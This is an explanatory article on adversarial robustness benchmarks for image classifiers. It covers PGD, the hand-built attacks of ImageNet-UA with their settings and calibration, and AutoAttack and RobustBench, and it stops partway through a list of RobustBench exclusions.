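# How many attacks a robustness benchmark needs: the cost of hand-built attacks and the case for generating them automatically

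## What an attack is, and what counts as a new one

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which run one or more attacks on test inputs with known labels, usually photographs, and count how often the model still answers correctly. Most benchmarks use only a few attacks, nearly all of which add small amounts to an image's pixel values. There are many other ways to alter an image, but for a long time someone had to design and program each one. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built eighteen attacks by hand for a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Hazra, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *RenderAttack*, produced 160 by converting existing programs that generate textures. Whether a benchmark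 needs so many depends in part on what counts as an attack, and researchers use the word in several senses.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a class, such as "chow chow" or "school bus". The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

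An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model predict wrongly. The alteration is often too slight for a person to see. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. The change must be limited, because an attacker who could do anything could paste a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog, and a model that then answered "cat" would be correct. The designer of an attack therefore defines a perturbation set S(x) for each image x, which contains all the altered versions that the attack allows. If the model classifies x correctly, an adversarial example is a member of S(x) that it misclassifies. An attack consists of a rule that defines S(x) and a method for searching S(x) for an adversarial example.

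The perturbation set is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and aim for. Aims differ from case to case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malware detector, whose defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters. NIST calls white-box access a very strong assumption. Carlini and colleagues still recommend it, because a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret and a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one.

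A threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If a defence's designers claim that it resists one kind of change up to a certain size, a successful attack using another kind, even one nobody had considered, reveals a useful fact about the defended model but does not refute their claim.

### Measuring a change in pixels

The usual way to define S(x) is to let the attacker change pixel values freely as long as the total change stays under a limit. The limit is the distortion budget, written ε. An Lp norm measures the total, and researchers call attacks of this type Lp attacks. Write δ for the list of changes. The L∞ norm of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring the sign. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Here are three ways to change an image of four grey pixels with the values 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and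 0.40:

| Change δ | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| (0.05, 0, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An L∞ budget of 0.04 allows the top two rows but not the bottom one, while an L2 budget of 0.05 allows the top and bottom rows but not the middle one. Neither perturbation set contains the other, and the difference becomes large in a full-sized image. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 4/255, a common L∞ budget, gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead turn a dozen pixels from black to white.

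Attacks also use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm, which is the number of entries that change. The choice of norm matters even among Lp attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to dense changes, spread over the whole picture, may be much weaker against sparse ones, and that the available benchmarks leave sparse changes out.

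### Searching the perturbation set

Nobody can check every member of S(x), and trying members at random is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker with white-box access can do better by computing which way to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse.

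The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test models and to train them. It needs a loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class y a high probability and large when it does not. For an L∞ attack, one step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ]

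The gradient ∇L contains one entry per pixel value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then takes the result back to the nearest point of S(x). Suppose the budget is 0.04, α is 0.01, and the gradient for a pixel of value 0.50 stays positive. After four steps the pixel is at 0.54. The fifth step would take it to 0.55, but the projection returns it to 0.54. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

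PGD can miss adversarial examples, so a model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robustness. To see how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out rare, isolated points where the loss is much higher. The finding also does not help against a defence that distorts the gradient. PGD then fails even though S(x) may hold as many adversarial examples as before. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues demand adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works.

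### Changes that are not additions to pixels

Nothing in this procedure requires δ to be a list of pixel changes. Kaufmann and colleagues write an attack in a more general form:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here A is any differentiable function that computes an altered image from the original image x and a list of numbers δ, the latent variables. The perturbation set contains every image A(x, δ) for which δ is within the budget. An Lp attack is the case A(x, δ) = x + δ, where the latent variables are added directly to the pixel values. In the Snow attack of ImageNet-UA, the latent variables are the brightness values of individual snowflakes. In its Elastic attack, they are a field of small shifts that determines which part of the original image each pixel takes its colour from.

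A toy version of Snow shows how different such a set can be. In it, one flake covers the second and third of the four grey pixels above. A single latent variable between 0 and 0.6 sets the flake's brightness, which A adds to both pixels, capping each at 1. At full brightness the image becomes (0.50, 0.80, 1.00, 0.40). One pixel has moved by 0.6, fifteen times the L∞ budget of 0.04, so no L∞ attack with that budget could reach this image. But the snow attacker can choose only the brightness, so it cannot make even the small change in the top row of the table.

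The search works the same way, except that PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ instead of the pixels. This requires A to be differentiable. If a step in the program that draws the snow blocks the gradient, PGD has no gradient to follow. The meaning of the budget ε also changes. It limits brightness for Snow and displacement for Elastic, so equal values of ε do not make two attacks equally severe, and someone has to choose a sensible value for each.

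### Three meanings of "a new attack"

A paper that announces a new attack may introduce a new perturbation set, meaning a new kind of change, as Snow was. It may instead introduce a new search method for a set that others already use, or only new code that implements a known method in another library.

Much of the literature is about how to search for a change that fools the model. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as straight and steps towards it, while the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises both the size of the change and the model's margin for the correct class. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods into two families. One, which includes PGD, looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, and the other looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Both families can search for the same kind of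 change.

Counting implementations separately raises the number further. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) started from 20 attacks and ended with 102 implementations, all within the four norms L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Performance differed substantially between versions of the same attack. APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library, on a scale where 100% means always matching the smallest successful change that any tested implementation found. The ART version reached its limit on model queries too early because it restarted from five random points instead of one.

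Better searches and sound code make the result for a given perturbation set more trustworthy, because a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. But they add no information about changes outside that set. The dispute over how many attacks a benchmark needs is therefore about perturbation sets, and a long list of attacks can hide how few of these sets it covers. The software library torchattacks lists 37 names, of which 21 contain "FGSM" or "PGD". PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page gives L∞ as the norm for FGSM, BIM, RFGSM and PGD. Recent research is similar. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reviews six attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA and AutoAttack), all of which work with Lp norms.

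A larger ε does not create a new kind of change either, since the larger set contains the smaller one. It can still change how defences rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for L2 attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

Real attackers don't have to limit their changes by an Lp norm. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimising anything. One case is little evidence about attackers in general, but a small Lp budget does not describe blurring and cropping well.

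### Adversarial training and unforeseen attacks

The distinction between kinds of change matters most for adversarial training, which is training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner layer is an attack: for each training image, PGD looks for the version in S(x) with the highest loss. The outer layer is ordinary training, except that the model learns from those altered images, with their correct labels. NIST lists two costs. Every update requires a fresh round of attacks, which makes training expensive, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls. Results from Kaufmann and colleagues for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, give an idea of the exchange. After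 standard training the model classified 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and none under an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. After adversarial training against L∞ changes the figures were 54.5% and 38.9%.

The formula contains S(x), so any protection the training gives is guaranteed only for the changes in S(x). An unforeseen attack is one that the maker of a defence did not train or tune against. In an earlier version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) also require that the attack leave the image's true label unchanged. Their example is online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

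Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on what the model was trained on. Snow is unforeseen for a model trained against L∞ changes, but not for one trained on snow. Once a benchmark is public, anyone can train against it, so its attacks stay unforeseen only as long as developers agree not to train on them. Kaufmann and colleagues require this of anyone who submits a defence to ImageNet-UA.

Kaufmann and colleagues also define unforeseen robustness, the quantity such a benchmark tries to measure. It is a model's average score over many random draws of an image and an attack, with the attack drawn from some population of attacks. On each draw, the model scores 1 if it classifies every member of the perturbation set correctly and 0 otherwise. Nobody has a list of all the ways an image might one day be altered, so ImageNet-UA uses a fixed list of eight equally weighted attacks instead. For those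 eight, the average is a measurement, apart from any errors the search missed. For any other attack it is an inference, and a less secure one than an opinion poll allows, because the eight were chosen for their diversity and effectiveness rather than at random. This leaves open how many kinds of change a benchmark must include before its score is evidence about unlisted attacks.

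## What it takes to build one attack by hand

ImageNet-UA shows what building attacks by hand involves, because Kaufmann and colleagues published the design and settings of every attack in it. The 2019 and 2020 versions added four attacks (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) to a few Lp attacks and an existing image-warping attack, Elastic. The 2023 version has nineteen attacks outside the Lp family. Kaufmann and colleagues count eighteen of them, all but Elastic, as new, but this includes the four from the earlier versions, so the later work added fourteen.

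### What earlier papers offered

Attacks outside the Lp family existed before 2019, but each paper usually introduced only one. In 2017 Logan Engstrom and colleagues fooled classifiers by rotating and shifting images, and Tom Brown and colleagues did it with a patch that covers part of the picture. In 2018 Chaowei Xiao and colleagues did it by warping images slightly, a method that became the basis for Elastic. Kaufmann and colleagues found too few suitable attacks in the literature to assemble a benchmark from them.

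Some of the earlier attacks depend on a generative model, a second neural network trained to produce images. The attacker searches for an input that makes the generator produce a misleading image. Kaufmann and colleagues object that such attacks are often hard to bound and prone to instability. The attack is also limited to the kind of image the generator was trained on, so a generator trained to edit faces can't be used to attack photographs of school buses.

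Other attacks rely on brute force. Rotating and shifting an image takes three numbers, an angle and two distances, so trying ten values of each means running the model 1,000 times per image. With a hundred latent variables, the same grid would have 10^100 points, so brute force suits only attacks with very few settings. *Foolbox* (2017), an early library of attacks, has several with only one setting. Its Gaussian blur attack uses a line search to find the smallest amount of blur that changes the model's answer. This measures how much uniform blur a model tolerates, but the attack cannot blur one part of the picture more than another. The Blur attack in ImageNet-UA has a separate setting for each pixel, so it needs gradients. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the gradient search in their benchmark with a random grid search of 1,000 tries per image, average accuracy under attack was 74.1%,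 compared with 7.2% using gradients.

The earlier attacks they name as suitable come from four papers. Three of the papers present attacks that change an image's colours, and the fourth presents Xiao's warping attack, so a benchmark built from these attacks would have covered two kinds of change.

### Requirements for a usable attack

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted every attack to be fast, easy to optimise, precisely bounded, portable between datasets and adjustable in strength, and to leave the content of the image recognisable. Many attacks lack precise bounds because they trade off fooling the model against keeping the change small, so the size of the change depends on how the search goes. That size may then differ between models, which makes their scores hard to compare. In ImageNet-UA, the budget on the latent variables fixes the set of possible perturbations before the search begins.

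### Making a visual effect differentiable

Building an attack starts with choosing an effect. Pixel, Snow, JPEG and Fog came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of common corruptions such as bad weather or heavy compression. Others came from computer graphics or from earlier attacks. Prison, for example, lays grey bars across the image and optimises only the pixels inside them, which makes it similar to the patch attack.

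Existing code for a corruption is only a starting point, because it picks the details of the effect at random and doesn't need gradients. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses Fog as both a corruption and an attack, and notes that only the attack generates its fog adversarially. To turn a corruption into an attack, someone has to rewrite the code so that a small change in its inputs makes a small, computable change in the image.

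An attack can be hard to build when it involves a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into small patches and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each patch as a sum of wave patterns. It then saves space by quantising, which means rounding the weight of each pattern to a multiple of some fixed number. If that number is 10, weights of 37 and 37.1 both become 40. A tiny change before the rounding usually has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and PGD can't use it to improve the attack. The JPEG attack avoids this problem by changing the weights in the encoded image, within an L∞ limit, and then decoding the result into pixels. Decoding is mostly multiplication and addition, so gradients are easy to compute through it. Kaufmann and colleagues took ideas for making the process differentiable from a 2017 paper by Richard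 Shin and Dawn Song.

Fog uses the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of drawing cloudy patterns. It starts with values at the four corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random offset. It fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way, then repeats the procedure on smaller squares with smaller offsets. If the corners are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the offset is 0.1, the centre becomes 0.6. The version in yamle, a software package that includes the ordinary fog corruption, returns a square map whose side must be a power of two, so a photograph 224 pixels wide needs a map at least 256 wide. The algorithm is easy to differentiate because every step is an average plus an offset. The attack treats the random numbers as latent variables, which PGD can adjust to thicken the fog wherever that most increases the classifier's loss.

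Snow is difficult to optimise because flake positions on a pixel grid are whole numbers, so they cannot be changed by tiny amounts. The attack therefore places the flakes at random and optimises only their brightness. It starts from a grid of numbers that are nearly all zero, applies a filter that draws a flake at each nonzero number, and uses PGD to adjust those numbers. In the early version, the flakes' intensities followed an exponential distribution, which gives many faint flakes and a few bright ones.

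Even Elastic, the one attack that already existed, needed changes. To make it work on high-resolution images, Kaufmann and colleagues smoothed its field of shifts with a Gaussian filter, which blends each value with its neighbours. They used the same filter in Blur, Mix and HSV, and Edge and Texture share a program that detects the outlines of objects. Although the attacks shared some parts, each still needed its own design.

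### Choosing the latent variables and their norm

The designer also decides which numbers the attacker may change and how to limit them. ImageNet-UA always limits these latent variables by their L∞ or L2 norm. An L∞ limit caps each variable separately, while an L2 limit caps their combined size. Snow has an L2 limit of 15 at medium distortion, so the attacker could change 225 variables by 1 each, change 900 by 0.5 each, or concentrate larger changes in a few flakes.

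The norm also affects the search, because PGD must project back into the allowed region after every step. For L∞ it clips each number, and for L2 it shrinks the whole list. An L1 limit on pixel values complicates the projection, because the region must also exclude pixels darker than black or lighter than white. Kang and colleagues therefore used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm instead of PGD for the L1 attack in the 2019 code. It sorts the pixels by the size of their gradients and moves the most influential ones as far as the limit allows.

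### The Wood attack, step by step

Wood overlays an image with rings like those on the end of a log. Kaufmann and colleagues give the formula for the rings as

F(x, y) = sin(√(x² + y²))

where x and y are coordinates measured from the centre of the pattern. The square root is a point's distance from the centre. The sine rises and falls as this distance grows, which produces alternating light and dark rings. The latent variables are inputs to this function, so an attacker who changes them bends the rings and moves light and dark areas about.

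A simplified case with one pixel shows how the search proceeds. Suppose the rings lie 0.1 apart, so that the shade at distance r is sin(20πr), where 1 is the lightest and −1 the darkest. Suppose also that the attacker can change r directly and that a darker pixel raises the classifier's loss. At r = 0.55 the shade is 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to r is the slope of the loss with respect to the shade times the slope of the shade with respect to r. Both slopes are negative here, so the gradient is positive and PGD increases r. On ImageNet, Wood's step size is 0.005 and its medium budget is 0.05.

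| Steps taken | Distance r | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.555 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.565 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 0.570 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 0.575 | −1.00 |

After five steps the pixel has reached the darkest shade and used half the budget. A sixth step would lighten it, and the gradient would then point back the other way. A pixel on the lightest part of a ring would need ten steps and the whole budget to become fully dark. The published setting is 80 steps, enough to cross the full allowed range four times. The real attack can use the extra steps because it changes the whole pattern at once, and the best shade for one pixel depends on all the others.

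The search begins from random values of the latent variables, so the benchmark score could vary between runs. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated two models with five random seeds each. The standard deviations of the score were 0.1% and 0.04%, so one run per model is enough.

### Settings for nineteen attacks

A step that is too small leaves the search unfinished, and one that is too large makes it jump past good solutions. Either way, the model looks more robust than it is. Kaufmann and colleagues ran extensive sweeps to find the most effective step size for each attack. These are their settings for ImageNet, with the eight core attacks first:

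| Attack | What the latent variables control | Norm | ε (low / medium / high) | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | weights in the JPEG-encoded image | L∞ | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 0.0024 | 80 |
| Elastic | the shift at each position | L2 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Wood | inputs to the ring pattern | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Glitch | shifts of the colour channels in horizontal bars | L∞ | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.005 | 90 |
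| Kaleidoscope | colours of polygons and brightness of their borders | L∞ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.005 | 90 |
| Pixel | how coarse each block of the image looks | L2 | 3, 5, 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Snow | brightness of individual flakes | L2 | 10, 15, 25 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Gabor | a sparse grid from which a filter draws striped noise | L∞ | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.0025 | 100 |
| Edge | pixels on the outlines of objects | L∞ | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.02 | 60 |
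| FBM | vectors that generate layers of cloudy noise | L∞ | 0.03, 0.06, 0.3 | 0.006 | 30 |
| Fog | parameters of the diamond-square algorithm | L∞ | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.05 | 80 |
| HSV | the image in hue, saturation and value | L∞ | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.012 | 50 |
| Klotski | the displacement of each block of the image | L∞ | 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Mix | how much of another image shows at each pixel | L2 | 5, 10, 40 | 1 | 70 |
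| Polkadot | sizes of coloured circles | L2 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Prison | pixels inside grey bars | L∞ | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.0015 | 30 |
| Blur | strength of the blur at each pixel | L∞ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.03 | 40 |
| Texture | how far areas between outlines fade to white | L∞ | 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 | 0.00075 | 80 |
| Whirlpool | strength of each whirlpool-shaped warp | L2 | 10, 40, 100 | 4 | 40 |

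Step sizes range from 0.00075 for Texture to 4 for Whirlpool, a ratio of more than 5,000, and step counts range from 30 to 100. Much of the spread in step size comes from differences in units, which can be removed by dividing each step size by the attack's medium budget. The step size is then exactly a tenth of the budget for nine of the nineteen attacks, including Wood and Whirlpool. For the other ten, it varies from 1/150 of the budget (Snow) to 2/5 (HSV). Setting the step size to a tenth of the budget would therefore have worked for about half of the attacks, but only a sweep could show which ones, and someone would still have to choose the budget first.

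The settings don't carry over well to other images either. For CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, ten of the nineteen attacks have a different step size, and only Edge keeps every setting unchanged. Scaling down the ImageNet settings would not have produced these values. Whirlpool's step is four times as large as on ImageNet, while Wood's is an eighth as large, with 70 steps instead of 80. Wood's search can therefore move each latent variable by at most 0.044 in total, less than half the width of the range that the medium budget allows.

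### Setting the distortion levels

Since ε means something different for each attack, each attack needs its own scale. In 2019 Kang and colleagues began by looking at images at increasing levels of distortion, and kept the widest range in which people could still recognise the content. They had found that too narrow a range can reverse a conclusion about which model is more robust. The images must come from attacks on well-defended models. An undefended model fails after a slight change, so an attack barely distorts the image even when ε is large, whereas the same attack distorts it far more against a strong defence.

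They then calibrated the sizes with adversarially trained models. The code that Kang and colleagues released in 2019 includes the procedure for calibrating a new attack. A researcher trains models against the attack at various sizes, tests them all, and records the best accuracy at each size, which Kang and colleagues call ATA. The researcher then selects six sizes at which ATA falls roughly as it does for L∞ attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255). The score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, is the sum of a model's accuracies at the six sizes divided by the sum of the six ATA values. A score near 100% means that the model does about as well as one trained against that attack.

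This calibration took a lot of computation, and it matched the attacks unevenly. Each training run on a 100-class subset of ImageNet took 90 passes through the data on a machine with eight graphics processors. The release includes 60 adversarially trained models, one for each of six sizes of ten attacks, and nineteen attacks would need 114. From the smallest size to the largest, ATA falls from 84.6% to 12.9% for L∞ and from 85.9% to 22.5% for Elastic, but only from 85.8% to 64.7% for Fog, even though Fog's largest size is 64 times its smallest. Four of the ten attacks have no calibrated sizes for CIFAR-10.

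The 2023 benchmark's score does not depend on adversarially trained reference models, and each attack has three levels instead of six. The scales also changed. For example, Fog's sizes ranged from 128 to 8,192 in 2019 and from 0.3 to 0.7 in 2023.

Kaufmann and colleagues then had human raters label images from the core attacks at medium distortion. The raters labelled 91.2% of these images correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. The study did not include the other eleven attacks, one of which, Mix, blends in a picture from a different class. Kaufmann and colleagues also timed all the attacks on a ResNet-50 with a single graphics processor, and found that most were not significantly slower than an equivalent PGD attack on pixel values.

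### From attacks to a score

The score of the 2023 benchmark is Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2. For a model f it is

UA2(f) = (1/|𝐀|) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

where 𝐀 is the set of eight core attacks, the sum runs over every attack A in the set, and Acc is the percentage of test images that f still classifies correctly under A with budget ε_A. The low, medium and high budgets give three separate scores, and UA2 without a label means the medium one. Because the eight attacks count equally, a model that keeps 40% accuracy under four attacks and 0% under the other four scores 20, and so does a model that keeps 20% under each.

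Kaufmann and colleagues limited the core to eight attacks to keep evaluation fast. They chose attacks that were diverse and remained effective on both small and large models. With the published settings, the eight need 740 gradient steps per image at one distortion level, whereas all nineteen would need 1,340 and their standard L∞ attack needs 50.

The other eleven attacks are mainly for tuning. Developers of a defence have to choose settings, such as the strength of adversarial training, and they need attacks to compare the options. If they used the core attacks for this, those attacks would no longer be unforeseen. The eleven also allow a fuller evaluation of a new technique. The score therefore leaves out more than half of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues built, including fog, even though the 2019 announcement had recommended it as one of four attacks to start with.

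### The cost of one attack

There appears to be no published figure for how many hours or lines of code one of these attacks takes. Hazra and colleagues attribute the small number of attacks outside the Lp family to the manual effort each one requires, but their abstract doesn't quantify that effort. It can't be worked out from ImageNet-UA either, because the dates of the early versions and the 2023 version don't show how many people worked on the fourteen attacks added between them, or for how long.

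*UNDREAM* (2025) describes a system in which switching to a new attack means changing one line of code, but that line only determines how the search updates the texture on an object. The figure therefore covers a new search method applied to the same kind of change, a change of texture. The system connects a realistic simulator to a differentiable renderer, which draws three-dimensional scenes in a way that gradients can pass through. This connection had to be built first, because existing attack libraries could not insert an updated texture into a simulation at each step.

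Without a figure in hours, the cost of an attack is best given as a list of tasks:

| Task | How often |
|---|---|
| Write the search loop and the code that runs and scores models | one-off |
| Choose an effect that changes the picture but not its correct label | each attack |
| Rewrite the effect so that gradients pass through it | each attack |
| Choose the latent variables and their norm | each attack |
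| Sweep step sizes and settle the number of steps | each attack, again for each dataset |
| Set the low, medium and high budgets | each attack, again for each dataset |
| Train reference models to calibrate the budgets (2019 method only) | each attack, at six sizes |
| Recruit raters and build the labelling interface | one-off |
| Have people label the attacked images | each attack |
| Measure running time | each attack |
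| Select the core attacks and set others aside for tuning | one-off, unless the collection changes |

Besides programming the attack, someone has to look at pictures to choose the effect and decide how much distortion is acceptable. A computer can run most of the sweep unattended.

Other researchers can use a finished attack without repeating the design work. The 2021 paper on knowledge-enhanced pipelines tests its defence against Fog, Snow, JPEG, Gabor and Elastic, and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still reports results for Gabor, Snow and Pixel. But researchers who reuse an attack may have to choose its budgets again. The 2021 paper sets ε to 20 and 40 for Gabor and to 0.75 in some of its Snow tests, and none of these values is among the sizes calibrated for ImageNet in 2019.

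## The case for a few attacks, done well

Many specialists would rather improve the few existing attacks than add new kinds. They worry mainly about false claims of robustness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These specialists argue that if researchers cannot reliably measure robustness to small pixel changes, testing against snow and wood rings as well will only produce more unreliable numbers.

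This view has led to two proposals. One is a small standard set of attacks within a single threat model, so that models' scores can be compared. The other is to have an expert design a new attack for each defence.

### Why keep to one perturbation set

When a benchmark's attacks all search the same perturbation set S(x), a natural way to combine them is to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. One attack fools it on 40 of them, and another on 35, including 10 that the first attack missed. The model's accuracy under both attacks is then 50%. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and adding a third attack can only leave the bound unchanged or lower it towards the true value.

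Attacks with different perturbation sets do not approach any such common value. Someone has to decide which kinds of change to include, how severe to make each one and how much weight to give it. ImageNet-UA could score the worst case over its eight core attacks instead of their average, but then the score would depend mostly on whichever attack was made most severe.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) repeats three of Nicholas Carlini's criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. He objected that DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, tested models under threat models they were not trained for, and used excessively large perturbations. The first two criticisms also apply to ImageNet-UA, but Kaufmann and colleagues designed it that way on purpose, to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

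### How AutoAttack works

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the best-known standard set, for L∞ and L2 changes. Croce and Hein had found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, and they wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size.

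APGD begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The long early stages let it explore the allowed perturbations, and the later, smaller steps refine what it has found.

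APGD removes the need for a step-size sweep like the one Kaufmann and colleagues ran for each attack. It needs only a loss and a region to project onto, so in principle it could also search latent variables, but Croce and Hein tested it only on changes to pixel values.

The two versions of APGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, whose gradient becomes so small when a model is nearly certain of its answer that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a model's class scores by 100 makes the model look far more certain without changing its answers.

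The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If the model classifies the image correctly, the loss is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest class scores in order. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. With scores of 1,000, 700 and 400, it is still −0.5, whereas the probability of the top class rises from about 95% to a value that the computer rounds to 100%. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, which tries to push the image into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

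The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. All four attacks have internal settings, such as the 75% threshold in APGD. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because they fixed these settings once and used the same values for every dataset, model and norm.

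Their results for four defences on CIFAR-10 show why they wanted attacks that work differently. One is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The others come from 2020 papers by teams led by Chang Xiao, Tianyu Pang and Alvin Chan. The figures are percentages of images that the model still classified correctly:

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by designers |
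|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Against ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. Against the other defences, at least one attack fails badly. Xiao's defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can make the model's scores jump, which makes gradients nearly useless. FAB achieved nothing against it, while Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, did better than the other three.

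AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, the two figures were 0.03 points apart, and the designers had used a search with 180 restarts that took much more computation than AutoAttack.

AutoAttack takes a fair amount of computation to run. An image that withstands every attack takes 1,900 iterations of the gradient attacks and 5,000 queries of Square Attack, compared with 740 gradient steps for the core attacks of ImageNet-UA. AutoAttack does save human effort, and anyone planning an evaluation knows the maximum amount of computation in advance. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the best possible attack.

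### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published models. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. The main leaderboards cover image changes up to a fixed L∞ or L2 size, such as 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. Submitters must normally share the trained network and make a paper about it public.

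They exclude three kinds of model, on the grounds that such models often make attacks harder without becoming much more robust:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values. These require attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker.
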